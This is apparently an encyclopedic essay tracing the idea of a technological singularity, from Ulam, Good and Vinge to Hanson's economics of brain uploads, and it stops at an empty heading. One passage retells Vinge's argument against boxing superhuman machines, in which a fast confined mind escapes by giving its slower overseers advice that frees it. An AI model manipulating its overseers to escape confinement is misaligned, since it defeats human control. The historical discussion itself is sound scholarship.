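# What Would Set Off a Singularity: Superhuman AI, Uploading or Collective Transcendence

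## What "singularity" meant before 1993

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history after which technology and society would change faster, or more strangely, than people can follow. Writers borrowed the word from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. In physics, it is a place where the equations stop giving usable answers, such as the centre of a black hole. Writers use the word for a similar point in humanity's future, but they have never agreed on what it would be or what would cause it.

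The disagreement goes back to three short texts, from 1958, 1965 and 1983. They describe different things rather than successive versions of one idea, and only one of them names a machine as the cause.

### A remark in an obituary

John von Neumann, a mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing, died in February 1957. In an obituary titled *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

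The famous "von Neumann singularity" rests on that single sentence, a friend's summary of one conversation, published after von Neumann's death. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity". He quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence just before, but not in this one. The quotation gives some idea of what was on von Neumann's mind. He feared that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science and that entirely different things might occupy people instead.

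Both men knew that "essential singularity" is a technical term. Near an ordinary singularity such as that of 1/x, a function heads off to infinity; near an essential one it settles toward no value at all, finite or infinite. Whether they meant it so strictly is anyone's guess. But on the next page Ulam writes that von Neumann's huge knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the mathematician's method for extending a function beyond the region where one already knows its values, and which cannot pass through a singular point. On that reading the remark is about the place where extending the past stops working. (Ulam also reports how well the method served von Neumann. Most of his guesses about the coming of the Second World War, and its course, were right. The further calamity that he thought extremely likely soon after it never came.)

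In Ulam's sentence, technological progress in general drives history toward this point. He doesn't mention thinking machines, even though von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata and the same obituary describes this work. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge read von Neumann's idea the same way. In *Technological Singularity*, which names superhuman intelligence as the cause of the singularity and lists several ways to reach it, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

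Others had described the same idea without using the word. Broderick (2012) points to an essay that the novelist Robert Heinlein published in the magazine *Galaxy* in February 1952, with a graph of "the curve of human achievement" and four ways to extend it toward the year 2000. Two of the extensions slowed down and two kept climbing, and Heinlein complained that people stubbornly prefer the flattest one as common sense.

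Acceleration alone is not enough to define a singularity. If some measure of technology doubles every ten years, it grows ever faster but stays finite, and no decade is more special than another. For a true singularity, the percentage growth rate must itself rise as the quantity rises. If growth is proportional to x² instead of x, the solution is x(t) = C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the finite date T. "Ever accelerating progress" fits either curve, and Ulam gives no reason why progress would reinforce itself strongly enough to produce the second.

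### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake people. Alan Turing, quoted in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expected people to hand all the problems of science to the machines, and thought that whether utopia or extermination followed would depend on how the machines dealt with the matter.

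The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper is about brains, memory and the physical basis of meaning, since Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The argument for the explosion takes only a few lines. Spelled out, it runs like this:

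1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine. A better designer should therefore manage something better than that.
5. The same holds for the successor, and for its successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", with human intelligence left far behind.

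Step 4 is implicit in Good's text. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

This argument covers only what follows if somebody builds the machine, so Good needed separate grounds for thinking that somebody would. One was financial. Good granted that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be a poor bargain, but guessed that anyone who could build it could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He had given more of the reasoning in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He observed that evolution needed billions of years to produce a baby, and that only about a million of those years passed in human form. He inferred that the hard part is to reach the latent intelligence of a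 small lizard. Getting from lizard to baby would cost many times more, but getting from an average baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. One could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and far more economical design.

Good's dates for the ultraintelligent machine were wrong. In 1962 he guessed it would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. These errors count against him as a forecaster, and perhaps against his view of the costs, but they don't weaken the five steps.

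The move from step 4 to step 5 is also weak, because "better" does not specify how much better. Suppose each new machine improves on the last by half as much as the last improved on its parent. The improvements never stop, but their sum never reaches twice the first one, so capability levels off. If each machine is instead better than its parent by a constant percentage, capability grows without limit. If each generation also takes half as long to design as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and the curve has a mathematical singularity. Good's premises are consistent with all three cases. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He calls it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to make itself smarter.

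In his 1962 essay, Good allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and end up as fast but uninspired clerks, translators and composers. He wondered in a note whether a brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, as firms and countries can when they grow too large. He also thought a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, in which case people should let it enlarge itself. The volume's editor added in brackets that some scientific problems, such as psychical research, could hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. The objection is sound, because thinking faster does not help much when something other than thinking limits progress. Good still considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

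### Vinge's wall

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, recalled in an interview that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the interview in its *Singularity* entry. In January 1983 he wrote a piece of about 900 words on the idea for the "First Word" column of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

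Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a kind of singularity, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people would no longer be able to understand the world. He believed the singularity already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

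Here the singularity is a limit on prediction. Its cause is greater intelligence, but the passage does not say whether that would be a computer, an altered human or something else. Nor does it say how fast change would come or describe minds building better minds. Vinge explained the reasoning more fully in the later interview: once the creative impetus no longer comes from humans, what follows is "in some sense unknowable". Forecasts about human inventors can draw on a rough knowledge of what people want and can do, which we lack for much cleverer inventors. Vinge kept to this explanation, telling an interviewer in Wired's *Singular Visionary* (1995) that he had chosen the word because things beyond that point are unknowable.

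This claim is persuasive as an observation about novelists, and Vinge acted on it. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), according to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters skip over the period in suspended animation and the singularity happens offstage. But it goes too far as a claim about the future. Greater intelligence makes particular inventions unpredictable, but some broad outcomes may still be predictable. A club player facing a grandmaster, for example, cannot foresee the moves but can foresee the result quite well. The black-hole image also blurs the difference between being unable to see past some date and having no theory that could apply there. An outsider cannot see into a black hole because of the horizon around it, whereas the theory fails at the centre.

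### What it is and what sets it off

Acceleration, a feedback loop and a limit of prediction can each occur without the others. Progress could keep accelerating for a long time with only human inventors behind it, which is what Ulam's sentence describes. A single mind cleverer than any human could make the future impossible to predict without ever building another mind. Good believed in the feedback loop and was willing to describe what would follow it. Although he wrote in 1965 that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", three years earlier he had imagined overpopulation because the machines had eliminated disease, and unemployment because they had designed efficient robots. He had also imagined a summit conference at which an American and a Russian machine decide to join up, which he thought a possible route to world government.

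Writers soon conflated these meanings. The dictionary's next citation after *Omni* is from a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in *Analog*. The story credits the singularity to Vinge but explains it in terms of Ulam's acceleration, as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Yudkowsky later sorted the usages into three schools, which the forum LessWrong lists as accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

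The early texts also blur the distinction between what a singularity is and what triggers it. A traffic jam illustrates the difference. The jam is a group of cars packed too closely to move at speed, and it may be set off by a stalled lorry, a closed lane or one driver who brakes too hard. Two people stuck in the same jam can agree on what it is but disagree about how it began. The trigger also needs the right conditions, since hard braking on an empty road doesn't cause a jam.

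Good described both the singularity, which in his case is the intelligence explosion, and its trigger, the first ultraintelligent machine. In 1983 Vinge defined the singularity but only partly specified its trigger. Ulam reported that history was approaching a singularity but named no particular event that would bring it about. One can therefore accept Good's self-improvement loop but doubt that a computer program will start it, or share Vinge's worry about prediction but expect the cause to be altered humans.

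Several proposed triggers have had serious defenders. One is **superhuman AI**, a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including designing machines. This idea developed from Good's machine, and his loop becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

**Uploading** means making a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would, and running the person's mind on it. The model is called a whole brain emulation, and the running mind is called an upload, or "em". Uploading is attractive because it might make it possible to copy a mind without understanding how it works.

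**Intelligence amplification** raises human intelligence with computers, interfaces or biology, without building a separate mind. Good's fallback was a version of this. If machines reached a limit, he hoped for an explosion through specially bred men and women, and he added that these geniuses might then find a way past the machines' limit.

**Merger** is the gradual joining of human brains with machine intelligence until nobody can tell the two apart. It could begin as amplification but has a different end point.

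**Collective transcendence** occurs when a network of people and machines becomes superhumanly intelligent, with no single mind in charge. The number of minds in such a network is hard to define. Good had already made a similar point about machines alone, remarking that if they communicated closely enough it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

Each of these candidates raises the question of **takeoff speed**, which is how long it takes to go from roughly human-level to far superhuman capability. In 1962, Good imagined medicine making giant strides every month once the machines were running. His other route, specially breeding geniuses, would have been slower because a genius has to grow up first, whereas a program can be copied in an afternoon.

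## Vinge in 1993: superhuman intelligence by any of four routes

Vinge's 1983 column left open what would produce the greater intelligence. He answered that question ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in March 1993. The paper predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter, and most later writers on the singularity cite one of the two versions.

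Vinge described the cause of the coming change broadly, as the creation by technology of "entities with greater than human intelligence". He saw four ways to get there:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that one could fairly call the users superhumanly intelligent.
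- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first route is AI in the usual sense. Vinge called the routes through computer networks and human-computer interfaces "intelligence amplification", and wrote that people who talk about creating superhuman beings are usually picturing an AI project.

Uploading isn't one of the four routes. In a debate with Vinge about the essay on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, the economist Robin Hanson took him to have disavowed uploading (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge answered that he didn't think he had written it off, and he saw a special virtue in it because it sidesteps most people's arguments that a machine mind is impossible. His reservation was about what an upload would amount to, which depends on a distinction explained below.

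Vinge counted the variety of routes as one more reason to expect the event, but that only works if the routes can fail separately. If each has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent when the four are independent, but only 30 percent when they all depend on the same breakthrough. Vinge granted in 1993 that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and he wrote in notes added in 2003 that the biological route depends on it too, though indirectly, so having four routes raises the odds less than it seems to.

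### A golden age instead

After quoting von Neumann's remark about accelerating progress, Vinge added that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this idea from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent's book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969).

Each generation of hardware is more complex than the last, and engineers keep up by automating part of the design work. If machines never become clever enough to take over the rest, hardware performance will level off. In that case, Vinge expected this to happen in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers that they could not improve much further. Signal processing might be superb, but no machine would ever wake up. The period would probably look like a golden age, but progress would be over.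 Vinge pointed out that Stent himself said transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his forecast.

So in Vinge's view, the acceleration that Ulam described will stop unless cleverer designers take over. Vinge applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects molecule by molecule. In a 1998 exchange with critics, he replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity, because the design problems would become too complex and progress as a whole would level off.

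The plateau did not come on schedule. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) observed that computing had reached petaflops (a million billion operations a second) and still seemed to be on track. Either human designers run out of ability later than he thought, or people with ever better tools can keep improving computers for a long time without creating superhuman intelligence. The second possibility is a problem for his account because the result would be neither a singularity nor Stent's golden age.

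The word "superhuman" also poses a difficulty. In the mailing-list debate, Damien Sullivan repeated the common observation that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747. He argued that companies already make things too big for any one mind, so the singularity has already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go. Vinge can't easily dismiss this, since his second route counts a network and its users as one entity. Vinge mentioned that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said much the same, putting the event centuries ago. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, also called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, he needs a threshold that a well-run company doesn't pass, and he never quite supplies one.

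### From cleverer minds to runaway progress

Vinge's argument for the runaway follows Good's loop but puts more emphasis on time. He wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human mind, there is "little doubt" that they can build a more intelligent one soon after. He argued that progress would be much faster once such minds drove it. That progress would include making still more intelligent minds, which would arrive even sooner, resulting in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

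Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, doubted the first step in 1998. He found human-level AI fairly plausible but the jump beyond it much less so. Vinge replied that, in his experience, most people found human-level AI harder to accept than the jump. That may be true, but it isn't an argument for the jump. Faster hardware will give a faster copy of the same mind, so the step is easy if speed alone counts as superhuman. But if a superhuman mind must also be better, somebody has to work out how to improve it, and faster hardware doesn't guarantee that they can.

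Vinge relied on a comparison with evolution for the second step. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it, so the world acts as its own simulator. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that run these experiments even faster should therefore open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

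The comparison leaves out where the simulations get their facts, and a simulation is only as good as the model behind it. A chemist can think through a hundred drugs in an afternoon, but finding out what one of them does to people over five years takes five years, at least until models of the body are much better. If a tenth of the time on a project is spent waiting like this, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster, though a tenfold speed-up across all of science would still be a revolution.

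Hanson also objected to the same step on historical grounds. Progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers became enormously faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. So processor speed doesn't seem to drive growth. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, suggested that computers were still too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter, but might dominate it within a few decades. Hanson granted that this was a plausible way to think about growth. But he estimated that the economy would then double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

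Vinge supports the third step by saying that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include making better minds. That is probably right, but he does not say how much better each mind would be, and Good's argument had the same gap. Hanson thought Yudkowsky had come closest to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky had put numbers on the fastest version of Good's loop, in which human-equivalent computers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one, then in six months. Hanson replied that when people did computer research, adding researchers had not shortened the doubling time in proportion, though he admitted that he lacked the figures. Yudkowsky said that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario.

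In 1998 Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence appears to be a plausible result of further technical progress, and once it exists, progress will take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Neither claim includes a runaway, and he called very rapid progress "just a plausible side effect". He also agreed that the great weakness of the word "singularity" is its suggestion that something becomes infinite. Hanson gave up in some exasperation, writing that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

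Hanson was right that this concept is thin, but it is the version Vinge stood by when pressed. It is hard to refute by showing that growth would be slower than he expected, because someone who rejects the second and third steps entirely can still believe in a singularity as Vinge defined it.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge drew his distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing against a safety measure. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their output and use it safely. Imagine, Vinge answered, that you are locked in your house with a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over a few years of your own time you would surely come up with some helpful advice that happened to set you free. (Those few years would last the masters a couple of minutes.)

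A prisoner like this has **weak superhumanity**, a human-level mind running at very high speed. Vinge thought it would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which the mind would experience as tens of thousands of years. **Strong superhumanity** is a mind of a higher kind. Vinge found it hard to describe, so he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At the prisoner's speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the mind would presumably still be a dog's. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

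The example shows that speed can't give a mind an ability it lacks altogether, but not whether humans lack any such ability. People with roughly the same brains went from the first farms to computers in about ten thousand years because, unlike dogs, they could write things down and build on what others had learned. A community of fast human minds might therefore make a great deal of progress, and might even work out how to do the rewiring. Hanson argued in 1998 that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition.

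He had also come to take seriously a less extreme kind of superhuman. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's, while its unconscious parts correlated vast amounts of information. It would seem much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. It would be more than a fast human, but not obviously as far above people as people are above dogs.

The distinction explains his reservation about uploading. He wrote on the mailing list that uploading in its most conservative form gives only weak superhumanity. The uploads would think faster, which the outside world would see as a form of superhumanity, but they "would not become much greater within themselves". By his own definition, a city of sped-up uploads might be enough for a singularity, but he thought the best guesses about what follows come from thinking about strong superhumanity. He expected strongly superhuman minds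 to copy and merge pieces of themselves after the singularity.

### The easier road

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route to superhumanity than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on that ought to be easier than working out "what we really are" and then building machines that are all of that. He added that amplification was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing, because every improvement in finding and sharing information is a small gain over natural intelligence. Even in 1993, he guessed, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

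Vinge's suggestions for research were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and office networks to make a group more effective than its members. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did. Direct links to the brain were harder, but he thought a link of 100 bits a second might be feasible, and even that would help stroke patients. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits a second, but it would require very precisely placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works. His only proposal for adding such a fast channel to the brain's existing ones was to grow it in while the brain formed, starting with animal embryos.

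The argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that building a thinking machine requires understanding the human mind, but engineers have since made much progress by training neural networks whose inner workings they understand poorly. Second, the human half of the partnership doesn't improve as fast as the computer half. In 2010 Vinge wrote that the human side of a network is limited to a few billion people while the machine side can grow much further, and that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs". Amplification could still be the easier way to begin and lose its lead later. Vinge had hoped that it would also be safer, but came to doubt it.

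### Dates, and reasons it might never happen

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based the window on trends in hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could put the gap at a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every eighteen months, the first gap takes about fifteen years to close and the second about fifty. Vinge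 also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only when hardware was well beyond the brain. Together, these points make 2030 look early as an outer limit, but he kept to it in the notes of 2003 and again in 2010.

Vinge was less sure that the singularity would happen at all. In 1993 he gave two reasons it might not. Neurons might be far more powerful than generally believed, or the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right in their arguments against machine minds. But if Penrose and Searle are right, that rules out only the first route. It doesn't prevent anyone from improving human brains. Vinge seems to have overlooked the other routes here, unless he thought they also need machines clever enough to design the next generation of hardware.

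By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection, that people might have all the hardware they need and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He offered a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what it can do. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and conceded that he had not defined "effectiveness". In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he called the future in which nobody ever gets the software right "The Age of Failed Dreams".

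Vinge wrote in 1998 that if people went on building large systems by deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's law and against a singularity. If unpredictable, biology-like methods took over, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Neural networks fit that description rather well. They arrived a little later than he predicted, but his forecast was still better than most in the field, and it counts against the objection he took most seriously.

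In September 1998 Vinge also ranked four outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked a very abrupt singularity arising from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small networked devices, as the most likely. No singularity, because of software complexity, was second. Amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as one compound creature. Vinge did not rank a stand-alone AI project, which most people now associate with him, although he still listed AI as a possible mechanism.

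The routes kept changing after that. By 2010 they were AI, amplification, computer networks plus humanity, and "Digital Gaia", his name for sensors and processors embedded in practically everything. He mentioned uploads only as one of the human-centred possibilities that enthusiasts had concentrated on. The event itself was still the arrival of creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Vinge wrote that people might "create (or become)" them. A machine that reached that level first would set off his singularity, and so would sufficiently altered people, even if nobody had built an AI.

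## Hanson from 1994: a transition set off by uploading

Five years before Vinge's paper, Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) described a robot surgeon uploading a patient who stays awake. The robot measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that imitates it, and the patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the robot makes the switch to the program permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next one. At the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Moravec used the story to argue that a person is a pattern, which can survive the loss of the material that carries it. He expected robots to overtake people and saw uploading as a way for people to keep up.

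Hanson was more interested in what uploading would do to wages. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that uploading could bring a sharp break in history even if nobody worked out how to build a thinking machine. After nine years in AI research, Hanson had the impression that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face. The essay appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine for technology enthusiasts, and both Moravec and Vinge commented on drafts.

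### Porting a brain

Hardware improves whether or not anyone understands thinking, so people may own computers as powerful as a brain long before they know how to program one to think. Until then, human intelligence stays valuable. A person with clever gadgets would produce far more than people do today, but the gadgets would produce much less without the person, so most people would still work for a living.

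Hanson thought that a brain might be easier to copy than to design. It consists of small parts, such as synapses and cells, each with a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours. Suppose neuroscientists learn how each kind of part responds to its neighbours, and can take one brain apart and record every part, its state and its connections. They could then build and run a model of the whole brain without understanding how it thinks. Similarly, programmers can port a program to a new machine without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it was written in.

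Hanson believed that a good enough model exists because ordinary physics is local, so each part of the brain responds only to what reaches it. Brains also tolerate small disturbances, so the model can get small details wrong. He conceded that the model might be hard to find. Early uploads that got something important wrong, such as the way hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or try to kill themselves.

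Hanson's argument requires an upload to behave like the original person, but it doesn't depend on whether the upload feels anything. With crude eyes and fingers, an upload could write novels or do mathematics, and with better bodies it could do most other jobs. Investors could then make money by creating uploads, and Hanson called the day they start doing so the "dawn". The trigger is therefore the first profitable upload. A laboratory might have uploaded somebody years earlier, at ruinous cost, without much effect on anyone else.

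### The contract lawyer

A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a copy of a trained upload can start work at once. Uploads can therefore multiply as fast as factories can make hardware for them, as long as somebody pays. To explain who would pay, Hanson gave the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, but she will agree to be copied if the copy would find its life worth living.

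Hanson gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose a contract lawyer earns $120,000 a year. Her uploaded copy borrows $100,000 at 10 percent interest to buy the computer it runs on, and repays about $26,000 a year for five years. Power, cooling and repairs come to $10,000 a year, and the copy needs another $4,000 for enough pleasures to consider life worthwhile. In total, it needs $40,000 a year and can earn three times that, so a lender has good reason to fund it even though it starts with only debt.

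The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage falls to $40,000. If clients spend a fixed $120 billion a year on contract lawyers, they can hire a million at the old wage and three million at the new one. At least two million of the three million would be copies of the same woman. Now suppose that hardware and power later cost a tenth as much, and that another upload will accept a tenth of the pleasures. The wage falls to $4,000, which is too little for any human lawyer to live on, and the same budget employs thirty million.

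The original lawyer's wage falls too, and she may wish that nobody had started copying. But if she refuses to be copied, someone else will agree to it. Hanson's argument holds as long as there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep wages up. Wages eventually fall in other trades too, because copies can borrow the money to train for them. Hanson did expect janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack good bodies.

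Hanson thought selection would push wages down to or near bare subsistence, even though few people today would work for so little. Lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, and copies of those few would soon make up most of the population. Over many rounds of copying, the attitudes that brought the best long-term return would spread. Some leisure might survive if it made workers more productive. Fear of death might disappear, because it would stop uploads from making copies for risky ventures that could leave the copies unable to pay their rent. Hanson thought successful uploads would treat the loss of such a copy like being too drunk to remember a party.

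Ordinary people would lose their wages but could still get richer if they owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads, or other assets whose value rises with the economy. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes objected that most people have little confidence they would get a share, and he called for a guaranteed basic income and for regulation to slow the change. Hanson replied that wages can stay far above the cost of making an upload only if someone prevents most uploads from existing. That follows from his argument, but it doesn't answer Hughes's worry about who would own the shares.

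### Seven millimetres tall

The lawyer and her copies could do all this at ordinary human speed. Uploads on better hardware could also run faster, and a fast mind would find a full-sized body far too slow. Hanson suggested a smaller body, such as a human-shaped one about 7 mm tall, roughly 1/260 of a person's height. If its feet moved at the same speed as ours, it would take 260 steps in the time we take one, so its brain would have to run about 260 times faster than ours to keep up.

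He assumed that running a brain model at normal speed takes 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. The small body's brain would then need about 2.6 × 10^17 instructions a second. He also assumed that engineers could build the nanomechanical computers Drexler had designed on paper, which have molecule-sized moving parts. Such a brain would fit inside the tiny skull and use about 16 watts. A human brain uses about as much, but this body would weigh only a few milligrams, so it would "glow like Tinkerbell" in air and might have to live underwater to keep cool. Billions of these bodies might live in one high-rise building, under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day. Nobody has built such computers, but the argument about wages doesn't depend on them because it applies at any speed.

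### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson (2016) expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em*, which applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to a world of cheap ems. He guessed they might arrive within about a century, when other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. He expected nearly all wages to be within about four times the cost of renting the hardware once a thousand people had been scanned and engineers had found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. Most pay would go to copies of the thousand most productive people. The typical em would run a thousand times faster than a human. Much of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that start with the working day and end or retire when it finishes. The era would last a year or two in human time.

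He also predicted that the em economy would double every few weeks, and a simple growth model shows how that could happen. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson noted that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. A textbook model with that share is Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital and L is labour. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both K and L doubles it. An economy that makes workers in factories can double its workforce quickly, which today's economy can't do. How fast it grows then depends mostly on how long the factories take to duplicate all its capital and workers.

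Hanson looked to ems for the next great speed-up in economic growth because labour is a large enough part of the economy for a cheap substitute to change the overall growth rate. Even radical nanotechnology, he argued, would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy.

Hanson estimated the doubling time partly from how quickly manufacturing equipment can reproduce itself. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, quoted one calculation in a review on Econlib. Some 3D printers could make about half of their own parts in three days, so a printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took just as long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in a review on his blog Slate Star Codex, quoted another estimate, that machine shops and factories take one to three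 months to make machines equivalent to their own. But an em economy would also have to duplicate its mines, power stations and chip plants, and a modern chip plant takes years to build. Hanson's estimate holds only if ems could do this far faster.

His other estimate came from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He found three eras of steady growth, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier one:

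| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another era follows, and speeds growth up by one of these same factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The figure of 6.3 years looks odd, because Hanson put the current doubling time at about 15 years. In his model the industrial transition is still under way, and growth is a blend of the farming and industrial rates. The halfway point is 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the two, giving a doubling time of about twelve and a half years. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, world output took nineteen years to double between 2000 and 2019, so the acceleration the model implies has not appeared.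 This changes the forecast less than one might expect, since starting from nineteen years still gives a next doubling time of four to seven weeks.

The forecast has varied considerably. In a message called *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave a range from one month to four years. By December 2000 his abstract gave a figure of days, though he wrote that the data only "weakly" suggested this. In IEEE Spectrum he gave a week to a month, reasoning that earlier eras had sped up growth by 60 to 250 times. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so his range fits the six-year doubling time better. In the book he used one month.

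The evidence for any of these figures is thin. Animal brains are not economic output, and without them the table has only two speed-ups. Open Philanthropy's essay treats the same history as continuous acceleration, in which a bigger economy doubles faster, without separate eras. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled the data himself, wrote that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to verbal debate. Hanson, too, called the historical pattern a weak clue, but thought it one of the few available. The pattern also doesn't show what would start the next era, and ems enter the forecast only through the argument about labour.

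### Bottlenecks and docile workers

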